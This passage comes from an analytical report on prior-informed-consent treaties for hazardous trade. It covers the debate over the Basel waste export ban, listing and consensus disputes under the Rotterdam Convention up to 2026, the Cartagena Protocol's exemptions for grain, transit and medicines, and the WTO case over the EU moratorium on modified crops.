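These examples are convincing, but someone would have to apply a test based on capacity, and Montgomery conceded that no world authority existed to judge whether a plant was adequate. A fixed list removes the need for that judgment, but it also shuts out some good plants. Even small changes to the list have been contentious. In 1998 the parties noted the "deep concern of Arab and other countries" about altering it, according to the Basel Action Network's *Final Decision on Annex VII* (1998).

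The loss of recycling is a more practical objection. Montgomery noted that even lead-acid batteries can be recycled safely and at a profit. Industry groups told the 1995 conference that a ban could close recycling businesses and leave many workers without other jobs, and Krueger reports that India and Brazil worried about the cost. Greenpeace correctly answered that clean scrap metal could still be traded freely, but this did not help a well-run battery recycler in India that depended on European supplies.

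On smuggling, Montgomery compared the ban to American drug laws and argued that governments can regulate a legal market better than an illegal one. Most of the scandals had involved shipments that Basel's original rules would already have prohibited. In 1991, for example, importers in Bangladesh bought fertiliser that turned out to contain dust from a copper smelter. Banning such a sale a second time would not have helped them. Countries that trusted the ban might also relax their own border checks.

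If the gap in disposal costs remains, closing the legal route gives exporters a reason to use an illegal one, for example by passing waste off as goods for recycling or reuse. But a ban also makes inspection easier, because a customs officer who finds hazardous waste bound for a banned destination does not have to check whether the paperwork is genuine. Greenpeace believed that the known frauds were the "tip of the iceberg". Montgomery replied that anecdotes were not data and that nobody knew the size of the illegal trade. This is fair, but it also gives Montgomery less reason to be confident that the ban would leave that trade unchanged.

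Greenpeace and the Basel Action Network relied mainly on a moral argument. Greenpeace held that no procedure could make it right to send waste from rich countries to poor ones. When the ban took effect, Jim Puckett, the Basel Action Network's director, praised it for legislating against "a free-trade in environmental costs and harm" (Break Free From Plastic, *Long Awaited Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries*, 2019). He added that using poorer countries as dumping grounds was "especially ugly" when exporters did it in the name of recycling.

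Montgomery answered that crossing a border does not make waste more harmful, and that if exporting it is wrong, rich states should not send it to each other either. But trade between rich states often takes waste to a better plant, whereas the trade that Greenpeace opposed depended on low prices in countries with weaker protection. The moral case for the ban is strongest where exporters save money because the waste is treated worse, and harder to make where the receiving plant meets the exporter's own standards.

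Supporters could also argue that a ban gives rich countries a reason to produce less waste. The effect is probably small on average. By Montgomery's figures, less than 0.5 per cent of industrialised countries' hazardous waste crossed any border, and the ban covered at most a fifth of that, or at most about one ton in a thousand. Krueger's higher estimates imply one to three tons in a hundred. For a company whose waste is unusually expensive to treat, the incentive could be much larger.

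### Whether better capacity would do instead

The amendment's preamble gives a single reason for the ban, that hazardous waste sent abroad, "especially to developing countries", has a high risk of unsound management. This is the objection about competence, and improving the importing state's capacity would address it more precisely than a ban does, because a ministry with chemists and inspectors could accept waste bound for a good plant and refuse waste bound for a bad one. In 2011 the parties accepted that the ban was only one way to protect developing countries, alongside strict use of the consent procedure, sound management and national laws.

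Capacity takes years and money to build. At the 1995 conference, the Philippines, speaking for the G-77 and China, complained that rich states could not offer protection from waste exports while limiting the money for training centres and technical help. Malaysia wanted the budget to rise by at least 30 per cent, but it rose by 10 per cent. For a country without a working inspectorate, a ban offered protection much sooner, at least against exporters that applied it.

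Even if chemists had helped Guinea-Bissau's government understand the risk perfectly, it could still have wanted the $600 million because the country was short of money. Article 4A removes such offers, but only when the waste comes from an Annex VII state that has ratified the ban. The country remains as poor as before, and a company in a state outside the ban can make it another offer. Debt relief or aid would address its need for money directly.

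The objection that officials consent to dangers borne by others is harder to answer. A ban protects the people of Abomey from German waste whatever their government wants. A better-trained ministry might not protect them, because it could choose the same site for the same political reasons, even if it lined the pit properly. Residents would need a say in the decision, or a court willing to hear them. They would need the same rights against waste from their own country, which an export ban does not cover. For example, most of the material at a South African mercury plant where two workers died came from within South Africa.

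## The Rotterdam Convention and standing decisions on chemicals, 1985–2026

Unlike waste, pesticides are products that people want to use. A government that keeps out an insecticide may save farm workers from poisoning but lose part of a harvest. The first international schemes for this trade relied on sharing information. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) issued a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and UNEP followed in 1987 with the London Guidelines on exchanging information about traded chemicals. In 1989 the two organisations added a voluntary consent procedure, which they ran together.

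Governments called for a binding version at the Rio summit of 1992 and adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998. It took effect on 24 February 2004, according to the Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2020). The Convention has 167 parties. Annex III, its list of chemicals subject to consent, began with 27 entries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), and now has 57.

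### One answer for every shipment

Under the Rotterdam Convention, an importing state decides once whether to accept a listed chemical. This published decision, called the import response, applies to every later consignment from any party until the government changes it. A decision under the Basel Convention covers only one load of waste, or at most a year's worth of similar loads.

A standing decision suits chemicals better than waste because drums of the same insecticide have much the same contents, while a drum of waste may contain almost anything. It also saves work, since a ministry with two officials has to make only 57 decisions, one for each listed chemical, however many shipments arrive.

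The drawback of standing decisions is that no government has to check where a particular consignment is going. Basel requires the exporting state to stop a waste shipment if it has reason to believe the receiving plant is unsound. Rotterdam requires hazard labels, safety data sheets for chemicals used at work, and advice to importing states that ask for it. If the importing state has consented without conditions, the exporter may sell to a dealer who pours an insecticide into unmarked bottles. Transit states have no veto, though they can ask for information about shipments of listed chemicals.

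### How a chemical reaches the list

The process usually starts when a party bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment. The party must tell the Convention's secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. Banned and severely restricted chemicals include those that a regulator refused to approve in the first place, or that the manufacturer withdrew, if there is clear evidence that safety was the reason. This narrows the gap that let American companies export leptophos.

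The secretariat has up to six months to check that a notification is complete. When it has complete notifications for the same chemical from two regions, it sends them to the Chemical Review Committee. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025) lists Europe as one of seven regions. A European Union ban therefore cannot start a review by itself, although it covers 27 countries.

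The committee consists of government-designated experts in chemicals management, who check, among other things, whether each ban followed a risk evaluation that used scientifically recognised methods. IISD's *CRC Recommends Subjecting Terbufos, Iprodione to Prior Informed Consent* explains that they are supposed to leave politics and economics to the conference of the parties. If they cannot agree, they may adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote. In September 2022 they examined notifications for ten substances and found that only methyl bromide and paraquat met the criteria, according to the *Summary report, 19–23 September 2022* (2022) in IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

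Countries that lack the means to assess a pesticide have another route. A developing country, or one with an economy in transition, can propose listing a pesticide formulation that is causing problems under local conditions of use. It need not have banned the product, and no other region has to support the proposal. The secretariat collects the additional technical information. This route would have suited Malaysia's Pesticides Board in the 1980s. But the harm must be severe and visible soon after exposure, so the route is little use against a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later.

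If the committee recommends adding a chemical to Annex III, it drafts a decision guidance document, which sets out the information supporting the notifications or the proposal. The conference of the parties then decides by consensus whether to approve the document and list the chemical.

In May 2025 the parties listed the insecticide carbosulfan and certain concentrated formulations of another insecticide, fenthion. The listings took effect on 22 October 2025, and importing states had nine months, until 21 July 2026, to send their responses, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III*. A state may consent, refuse, or consent subject to conditions. If it refuses, it must stop domestic production for its own market and imports from every other source. A government that is not ready may send an interim response, which can be a provisional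 decision or a request for information or help.

The secretariat circulates the responses every June and December. Exporting states then have up to six months to make their exporters comply. If a government refused carbosulfan on the last permitted day, its refusal would be due in the December 2026 circular. Exporting states would then have until June 2027, two years after the listing, to enforce it. The importing state could ban the chemical under its own law much sooner, but it would have to stop shipments at its own border.

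### When no answer comes

Article 11 covers importing states that have sent no response, or an interim response that contains no decision. Exporting states must block exports of the chemical to these states unless the importing state has registered it, there is evidence that the country has used or imported it before and has not prohibited it, or the exporter has obtained the importing government's explicit consent. That government should reply to a request for consent within 60 days. Because the exceptions are wide, the rule mainly protects countries from chemicals that are new to them.

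The protection also lasts only one year, starting six months after the secretariat first reports the missing response. If the secretariat reports in December 2026 that a country has not answered about carbosulfan, exporting states must apply the block from June 2027 to June 2028. After that, the Convention no longer prevents the export. The drafters intended Article 11 for "exceptional circumstances", but in June 2026, 109 parties had at least one response missing, according to the joint secretariat of the chemicals and waste treaties (BRS Conventions, *The 63rd edition of the Rotterdam Convention PIC Circular is now available*, 2026).

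Under the Rotterdam Convention, unlike Basel, an importing state's silence eventually has the same effect as consent. This is reasonable where farmers already depend on a pesticide, since a permanent block would hurt them whenever their ministry failed to respond. It is harder to justify for a country that has never used the chemical. A ministry with nobody to assess the risk will probably be no better informed a year later.

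### Banned at home, but not on the list

Governments have banned many chemicals that are not in Annex III. For these, Article 12 requires the exporting country to notify the importing country, but not to get its consent. Suppose country A bans a weedkiller that a company there still wants to sell to country C. A must notify C before the first export after the ban, and again before the first export of each calendar year. C should acknowledge the first notice. If A hears nothing within 30 days, it must send a second notice and make reasonable efforts to ensure it arrives. A may then allow the export, even if C has objected.

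The yearly notice improves on the old OECD scheme's single notice, but the duty applies only to states that have themselves banned or severely restricted the chemical. If the weedkiller is legal in country B, a company there can sell it to country C without any notice under Article 12.

The European Union (EU) goes further than the Convention. Its rules cover exports to every country, including those outside the Convention. Exporters need only send notice for some chemicals that the EU has banned or severely restricted. But if the ban or restriction covers a whole Convention use category (pesticides or industrial chemicals), they generally also need the importing government's explicit consent, even if the chemical is not in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025), the EU added 44 substances to its export control list from 2020 to 2022 because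 of its own restrictions and four because of new listings under the Convention. The consultancy CIRS Group reports that dozens more came under control on 1 October 2026.

EU member states processed 7,233 requests for explicit consent in those three years, more than twice as many as in 2014–2016. Importing governments answered 58 per cent of them. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system, sends reminders after 30 and 60 days, according to the European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2018).

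If there is still no reply after 60 days, the authority in the exporter's country may waive the need for consent if certain conditions are met. It can also do so for some exports to OECD countries. Waiver requests rose from 571 in 2017–2019 to 1,328 in 2020–2022. Under the European rule, too, an export can therefore proceed without a reply, but an official has to decide each case in consultation with the Commission.

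### How a few states can block a listing

The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria for Annex III, but has still not listed it. In May 2025, six states again opposed the listing. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) reports that they cited chrysotile's economic importance and a lack of scientific evidence about its effects on health. Belarus, one of the six, had only just joined the Convention.

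The 2025 conference deferred eight proposed listings. The table shows which states opposed each one, where the Bulletin or the Council names them.

| Substance | Use | Opponents in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Several, not named |
| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Industrial material | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
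| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Industrial chemical | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | Iran, Russia; India had reservations |
| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela |

The delay over chlorpyrifos was especially strange because four days earlier, at the same gathering, the parties to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants had agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions. Some states argued that other treaties already controlled the trade in mercury and methyl bromide well enough.

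Opposition to listing a chemical can fade. The conference accepted in 2015 that the fenthion formulations met the criteria, and ten years later nobody objected to listing them. All eight deferred substances return to the agenda in April 2027. According to the BRS Conventions, the committee has also recommended listing another pesticide, methyl-parathion.

The best argument for consensus is that a listing binds every party. A state can opt out of a new annex, or of changes to the other annexes, but not of an addition to Annex III. Still, a listing requires little of a state that objects to it, which can go on using the chemical and exporting it to any country that agrees to take it.

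Importing states lose more when a listing fails. They can still ban chrysotile under their own laws, but the Convention does not oblige exporting states to help enforce the ban. An exporting state that has not banned or severely restricted chrysotile at home does not even have to notify the importing state of its exports.

### Attempts to allow a vote

In October 2016, twelve African states proposed changing Article 22, which contains the consensus rule. They withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

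Switzerland, Australia and Mali then proposed a way round the rule, although Mali later withdrew its sponsorship. As they explained in a brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023), a new Annex VIII would cover chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to list. States that ratified the amendment could add a chemical to this annex by a three-quarters vote. Exporters in those states would then need the importing government's explicit consent, even if the importing state had not ratified.

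The Convention allows amendments by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails, so the sponsors needed fewer votes to amend the treaty than to add a chemical to Annex III. Nigeria called for the vote on the last day of the May 2023 conference. Russia appealed twice against holding it, and the secret ballots on those appeals took several hours. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) reports that 92 of the 132 parties voting supported the amendment, fewer than the 99 needed.

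Even with seven more votes, the annex might have achieved little for years. Three quarters of the parties would have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and the Basel Ban Amendment had taken 24 years to meet a similar requirement. A chrysotile exporter could also have stayed outside the annex and kept selling as before. The sponsors acknowledged that such exporters would have no new duties, but pointed out that importing states would at least have the guidance document.

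In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed allowing the conference to drop any item that it had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings. A state could then have permanently blocked a proposed listing by objecting three times. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

### Whether listing amounts to a ban

Some opponents of listing pesticides say the Convention's modest legal effect is irrelevant because buyers treat listed chemicals as banned. Brazil argued in 2025 that private certification schemes for farm products blacklist pesticides in Annex III, leaving farmers with higher costs and no good alternatives. It wanted FAO and the World Health Organization to ensure that listing would no longer count towards classifying a pesticide as "highly hazardous". It also wanted a permanent committee on the Convention's effectiveness.

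The EU replied that the conference could not give orders to other organisations, and that the effect of certification on farmers was not a criterion for listing. The reply is legally sound but does not refute Brazil's claim about the market. Observers at the conference disputed that claim, saying that the main certification bodies already treated the proposed chemicals as hazardous, although the parties had not listed them. If so, blocking a listing does little to protect farmers from blacklisting.

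Brazil's concern about official policy has more support. IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape* confirms that listing can cause a pesticide to be classed as "highly hazardous". It also confirms that the Global Framework on Chemicals, a separate, voluntary agreement, aims to end the use of such pesticides by 2035. Sassmannshausen's *Delegates Clash Over Hazardous Pesticide Metrics At UN Chemicals Summit* (2026) reports that when the Framework's conference opened in Geneva in November 2026, African states and health groups clashed with pesticide manufacturers over whether to measure phase-outs strictly or rely on voluntary pledges. A country that depends on paraquat therefore has some reason to fear that a duty to ask for consent will turn into pressure to stop using the pesticide.

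A narrower remedy would be to separate the two lists, so that a chemical could become subject to consent without automatically counting as highly hazardous. The 2025 conference took a small step towards this by inviting the FAO and World Health Organization experts to discuss the link. Separating the lists might make it easier to agree on the pesticides, but it would not help settle the disputes over chrysotile and mercury, which the parties propose to list as industrial chemicals.

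## The Cartagena Protocol and what it exempts, 1995–2026

The Cartagena Protocol applies prior informed consent to living modified organisms (LMOs), such as maize with an added gene that makes it poisonous to insects. Many LMOs can reproduce after they arrive, and a government that lets one in by mistake may never get rid of it, so a decision before the first import is especially valuable. The same maize can be shipped as seed or as cattle feed, and the negotiators argued for years over whether both should require the importing state's consent.

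### The dispute over grain

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity obliged its parties only to "consider the need for" a protocol on living modified organisms, because governments had disagreed about whether to promise one. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, the convention secretariat's history of the negotiations, reports that a large majority of delegations favoured a protocol at an expert meeting in Madrid in July 1995. That November the parties set up a working group to negotiate one and asked it to try to finish in 1998.

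The group met six times without reaching agreement. At its last meeting, in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the chair wrote a compromise text himself. Governments would not adopt it and suspended the conference they had called to approve the treaty.

By then the negotiating countries had formed five groups. The Miami Group consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, all large exporters of farm products. The Like-Minded Group brought together the other developing countries of the G-77 and China. The EU and the states of central and eastern Europe each negotiated as a group. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed the Compromise Group, which New Zealand and Singapore later joined. Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister who presided, eventually seated himself and one team from each group at a six-sided table, with everyone else behind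 them.

The hardest point was commodity LMOs, meaning organisms for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. Some developed countries argued that grain for eating posed no significant threat to biodiversity. Many developing countries replied that it could escape or that someone could plant it. Both sides had a point, because a maize kernel is a seed whatever its intended use, but nearly all of a cargo will be processed or fed to animals. Exporters also had much more to lose from a consent rule on grain than from one on seed, because it could hold up the trade in staple foods.

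The Like-Minded Group wanted the full consent procedure for the first import of any LMO, with importing states free to waive it for commodities. The Miami Group wanted commodities left out. The EU proposed that the parties decide the question at their first meeting. In September 1999 the Compromise Group suggested a separate, lighter procedure for commodities, and the other groups agreed to work on it.

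Mayr's draft of December 1999 would have let exporters ship a commodity to any party that had not responded within 270 days. The Miami Group was broadly satisfied, but the Like-Minded Group and the Compromise Group objected to treating silence as consent. Under the final text, silence implies neither consent nor refusal. Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it took effect in 2003.

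### A first delivery of maize seed

The Protocol's advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure applies when, for example, a company in one member country wants to sell modified maize seed to farmers in another that has never imported that variety. Article 7 limits the procedure to the first intentional movement of a living modified organism (LMO) "for intentional introduction into the environment" of the importing state, which includes sowing it in a field. Most developing countries had wanted the procedure to cover every shipment, but delegates agreed in February 1999 to limit it to the first.

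The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) sets out the procedure.

1. A notifies C's competent authority in writing, or makes the exporter do so. Annex I sets the minimum contents of the notice, and A's law must require the exporter's information to be accurate. Canada had wanted the importer to give notice and answer for its accuracy, which would have put both duties on a company in C.

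2. C acknowledges the notice within 90 days. It states when the notice arrived, whether it appears complete, and whether C will follow its own regulations or the Protocol's decision procedure. Those regulations must be consistent with the Protocol.

3. Within the same 90 days, C also tells the notifier whether the seed must wait for written consent. The alternative is to let it go ahead if at least 90 days pass without any.

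4. C ensures that someone carries out a scientific risk assessment. It may make the exporter do the work and the notifier pay for it. This helps a ministry that has no geneticists, although the ministry must then judge a study by the company selling the seed.

5. If C has required written consent, it has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It may also ask for more information, which stops the clock until the answer arrives, or extend the deadline by a defined period. An approval covers how C will treat later imports of the same organism.

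Under the Cartagena Protocol, the importing state must give reasons for its decision unless it approves the import unconditionally. The Basel Convention has no such requirement. The importing state can refuse even if the harm is scientifically uncertain, though trade law may limit how far it can rely on this.

If C misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent. C can consent tacitly only if it chose that option in writing at step 3. The United States had wanted consent to follow automatically after a fixed period, while many developing countries opposed any deadline because they lacked the staff to meet one. By the Cartagena meeting, the remaining options were 180 days, 270 days or "a reasonable period of time".

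Like Russia's later proposal for the Basel Convention, the Protocol's deadline does little for an exporter, because C's silence does not count as consent. If C writes to extend the deadline, the company may not even have grounds to complain that C is late.

Under Article 12, C can change its decision at any time because of new scientific information about possible harm. It must tell earlier notifiers about the change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A or the exporter can ask C to reconsider if circumstances have changed or there is relevant new evidence, and C must reply with reasons within 90 days. Withdrawing an approval stops later deliveries but doesn't remove seed that farmers have already sown.

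Article 25 lets a state affected by an illegal shipment ask the state of origin to take the organisms back or destroy them at its own expense. But a shipment is illegal only if it breaks the domestic measures that a party has adopted to carry out the Protocol, so the remedy is weakest where the legislature has not passed any.

### Grain, a laboratory strain and a vaccine

Now suppose exporters in A have three other consignments for C: maize grain for cattle feed, modified bacteria for a sealed laboratory, and a vaccine for people that contains a live modified virus. The Protocol regulates each less strictly than the seed. In the table, C has not waived the usual procedure for seed.

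| Consignment | Does the Protocol require notice to C first? | Does it require C's consent? | What must the shipping papers state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize seed for sowing | Yes, for the first import | Yes, for the first import | That these are LMOs, with their identity and traits, and that the shipment complies with the Protocol |
| Maize grain for feed | No | No, but C's own law may | That the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not for release into the environment |
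| Bacteria for a sealed laboratory | No | No, if the laboratory follows C's standards | That these are LMOs, how to handle them safely, and who will receive them |
| Live vaccine for people | No, if another international body or agreement deals with it | No, on the same condition | Nothing under the Protocol |

Under Article 11, a government that approves a living modified organism for domestic use as a commodity, such as grain, must inform the other parties within 15 days if the organism may be traded internationally. It does this through the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's information-sharing system. An importing country can then ask for more details and decide about imports under its own law.

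Article 11 of the Cartagena Protocol, which covers living modified organisms intended for food, feed or processing, does not require anyone to notify the importing state of a shipment. If that state is a developing country or has an economy in transition, and has no suitable law, it can declare through the Biosafety Clearing-House that it will decide before the first import of such an organism. It must base the decision on a risk assessment and make it within 270 days. If the state has neither a law nor a declaration, Article 11 does not require the exporter to wait for a decision.

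The "may contain" label was among the last points the negotiators settled. Mayr read out a final change to the clause on grain just before governments adopted the treaty. An exporter can state that a cargo "may contain" LMOs without separating modified maize from ordinary maize. The treaty left the parties to decide later how precisely the papers should identify the organisms.

Article 6 exempts living modified organisms (LMOs) intended for contained use from the consent procedure. Contained use means work in a facility where specific measures effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside environment. The reasoning is that bacteria that stay in the laboratory cannot harm wild species. Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland at first wanted to exclude contained use from the Protocol altogether, while most developing countries wanted to include every use. As a compromise, the Protocol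 covers these organisms but does not require consent to import them under its procedure.

The exemption for contained use applies only if the laboratory follows the importing state's standards. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), a review of national reports, found that 80 per cent of parties regulated contained use. It is unclear whether the exemption applies where the importing state has no standards.

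Article 6 also exempts organisms in transit from the consent procedure. If the bacteria, or even the maize seed, pass through country B, B can regulate their transport under its own law, but A does not have to notify B. Many developing countries had wanted notification to be required. Under Basel, B could have required its written consent. The weaker rule is hard to justify by the risk alone, since seed that spills from a lorry in B can grow there as it can in C.

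Article 5 exempts the movement of medicines for humans, such as vaccines, if "other relevant international agreements or organisations" address them. The Miami Group argued that medicines would not harm biodiversity, and some delegations thought the World Health Organization should deal with them. The Like-Minded Group worried about new treatments such as gene therapy, for which no international standards existed. The negotiators compromised by limiting the exemption to medicines that other agreements or organisations address.

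The exemption does not cover a vaccine for cattle, even if it contains the same virus as an exempt human vaccine. It also does not cover a human treatment that no other international body deals with, although the treaty does not specify how fully another body must deal with a treatment for the exemption to apply. The importing country may still require a risk assessment of any medicine that is a living modified organism before deciding whether to import it. The Protocol does not apply to a vaccine that contains no living organism.

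Importing states can create further exemptions. Under Article 13, an importing state can announce through the Biosafety Clearing-House that certain living modified organisms may arrive at the same time as the notice, or that they are exempt from the advance informed agreement procedure. It must ensure that adequate safety measures apply, but it does not have to explain its choice, as an earlier draft would have required. Article 14 allows the importing and exporting states to replace the Protocol's rules with their own agreement if it gives no less protection. The Protocol's parties can also decide collectively to exempt an organism that is unlikely to do harm.

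Articles 13 and 14 are easier to reconcile with prior informed consent than the exemptions for grain, transit and contained use, because a government entitled to agree to one shipment can reasonably agree to a whole class of them in advance. The other exemptions apply whether or not a country wants them, and it then has to rely on its own law.

### How much of the trade needs agreement

In the Convention's 2020 review, only 19 parties, or 21 per cent of those that answered, reported receiving notice of an LMO for release into their environment during the latest reporting period, and even fewer had taken a decision on one. Because the review counted parties and not shipments, it does not show what share of traded LMOs goes through the full procedure.

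The share of trade in modified organisms that needs agreement is probably tiny by weight. A farmer sows roughly 20 kilograms of maize seed on a hectare and harvests several tonnes of grain, and only the first import of each modified variety needs agreement. But weight is a poor measure of the risk, because buyers intend every kernel of seed to grow.

The consent rule is arguably hollow, because it leaves out grain, the largest part of the trade, even though grain can grow if planted. The danger is greatest where a crop can breed with wild relatives and traditional varieties. Mexico, where people first domesticated maize, asked the negotiators to pay particular attention to such places. A Mexican farmer who sows a handful of modified grain imported as feed creates much the same risk as one who sows modified seed from a dealer, but the Protocol requires prior notice to the government only for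 the seed.

On the opposite reading, the negotiators aimed the rule at the riskiest use. The Protocol exists mainly to protect biodiversity, and sowing a new crop across thousands of hectares exposes far more wild plants and insects to it than grinding the harvest into feed does. A ministry with two officials would do better to spend its 270 days reviewing the seed. The importing state can still refuse the grain, and Article 11 gives it information it might otherwise lack.

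The second reading explains the design better, but it relies on importing states having their own laws. Most do, at least on paper, and in the 2020 review 83 per cent of parties had rules for deciding on imports of commodity LMOs. But only 55 per cent had fully introduced the measures needed to carry out the whole Protocol, and the figure was 30 per cent in Africa and 8 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Fewer than half of the parties considered their biosafety staff sufficient.

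These countries lose the exporting state's help when the cargo is grain rather than seed. The exporting state must ensure that the importing country is notified of a seed shipment, and the seed may not leave until that country has agreed. For grain, the importing country's own officials have to learn that a variety exists, decide whether to accept it and find it at the port.

### Trade with countries outside the Protocol

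The United States helped negotiate the Protocol as a member of the Miami Group but has never joined it. The duties to notify and to wait for consent apply only to movements between parties, so they do not cover an American company's shipment of modified maize seed to a country that has joined. That country can still require an application under its own law and refuse the seed, but the Protocol does not oblige the American government to stop a refused shipment.

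Article 24 requires only that trade between parties and non-parties be "consistent with the objective" of the Protocol, which is to help ensure adequate protection when LMOs cross borders. Parties may make separate agreements with non-parties for this trade, but unlike Article 11 of Basel, Article 24 does not make trade depend on them.

Some delegations had proposed banning trade in LMOs with non-parties, much as Basel does for waste. They feared that countries outside the treaty would gain a commercial advantage, and they wanted to give states a reason to join. The chair dropped the ban from the 1999 compromise text.

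Those fears were reasonable, because an exporter in a country that has joined the Protocol now has duties that its American competitor does not. But a ban on trade with non-parties would have hurt parties much more than Basel's does. A country can usually do without another country's waste, whereas a ban covering commodities would have forced parties to give up modified grain from the United States, and many would probably have stayed out of the Protocol instead.

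### The October 2026 meeting

The parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, when a review of the Protocol's effectiveness was due. In Nairobi that August, delegates had prepared a recommendation on the Protocol's implementation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The review's indicators, in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, cover matters such as national laws, staff, risk assessments and shipping papers. They no longer include the number of parties that have received a notification, which came closest to measuring how widely states use the consent procedure.

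The parties adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the wider conference took decisions on subjects including the risk assessment of LMOs and synthetic biology. Neither account mentions any change to the Protocol's exemptions.

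## Reasons for refusal and the limits set by trade law, 2003–2025

A government that refuses a shipment under one of the three consent treaties may have to defend the refusal under trade law. Most parties to these treaties also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise not to block each other's goods without an accepted reason and can bring complaints before panels. The consent treaties differ in the reasons they require for a refusal, so a government may begin a dispute with a file of evidence or with only a one-line refusal.

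### What a refusing government must show

The Basel Convention does not require a state to give reasons for refusing a shipment of waste. Its preamble, in InforMEA's text, recognises every state's "sovereign right to ban the entry or disposal" of foreign waste. A government may turn away used batteries because it distrusts the recycler or because it wants to protect local battery collectors from competition. The Convention restricts consent more than refusal. Under Article 4, an importing state must keep waste out if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed soundly.

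The Rotterdam Convention does not require reasons either, but under Article 10(9) a government that refuses a chemical must also prohibit local production of it for the home market, and any conditions it places on imports must apply to local producers too. This makes refusal unattractive to a government that only wants to help its own manufacturers. Officials in an exporting country can find out whether a local factory still sells a refused insecticide more easily than they can find out why the ministry refused it. The rule places no burden on a country that does not make the chemical, and it does not stop a government from refusing one insecticide to help the local maker of another.

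Article 15 of the Cartagena Protocol requires the risk assessment behind a decision to be scientifically sound and use recognised techniques, but the assessment does not have to settle every question. For example, it might find that a modified maize can cross with a wild relative, when nobody has studied whether the offspring would spread. Article 10(6), in the Centre for International Law's text, allows the importing state to refuse the seed despite that gap, to avoid or minimise the possible harm. Article 11 contains the same rule for grain.

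Article 26 adds a limited economic ground. An importing state may consider socio-economic effects that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, especially the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. It could count the loss to villages whose traditional maize might change through cross-breeding. It probably could not count its farmers' losses from cheap imported grain, because those result from the price rather than any effect on biodiversity. Any such consideration must also be consistent with the state's other international obligations, including its trade agreements.

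The negotiators never settled how the Protocol relates to those agreements. In a dispute, the exporting country can cite a clause of the preamble stating that the Protocol does not change any party's existing rights and obligations. The importing country can cite the next clause, which states that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to other treaties.

### The European moratorium on modified crops

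The EU required companies to get approval for each modified crop before selling it. In June 1999, five member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Companies could still apply, but for several years no application reached final approval. Some national governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. Greece, for example, banned imports of Topas 19/2, a modified oilseed rape.

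The United States complained to the WTO about an alleged EU moratorium on modified products on 13 May 2003, as did Canada, and Argentina followed a day later, according to the WTO's summary of the case (2006). The American government was also worried about sales outside Europe. UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, notes that the United States blamed the moratorium for decisions by some developing countries to restrict modified products. The EU denied that a moratorium existed and argued that it was defending every government's right to assess such products carefully before letting them onto the market.

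The case depended on the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. The panel read the agreement broadly enough that a modified plant that spread where it was unwanted could count as a pest, so the agreement also covered most environmental objections to modified crops.

Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement require governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. A regulator may wait for the information it needs to judge a crop's safety, but the EU's work on better legislation did not justify holding up applications.

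Article 5.1 requires a government to base a protective measure on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 forbids it to maintain the measure without sufficient scientific evidence. When there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, Article 5.7 lets the government act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The panel issued its report on 29 September 2006, more than three years after the complaints. The Global Farmer Network, a farmers' advocacy group, counts nine national bans in the case, imposed by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg.

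| European measure | Finding | SPS rules breached |
|---|---|---|
| General moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | Undue delay | Article 8 and Annex C |
| Handling of 27 individual products | Undue delay for 24 of them | Article 8 and Annex C |
| Nine national bans | None had an adequate risk assessment behind it | Articles 5.1 and 2.2 |

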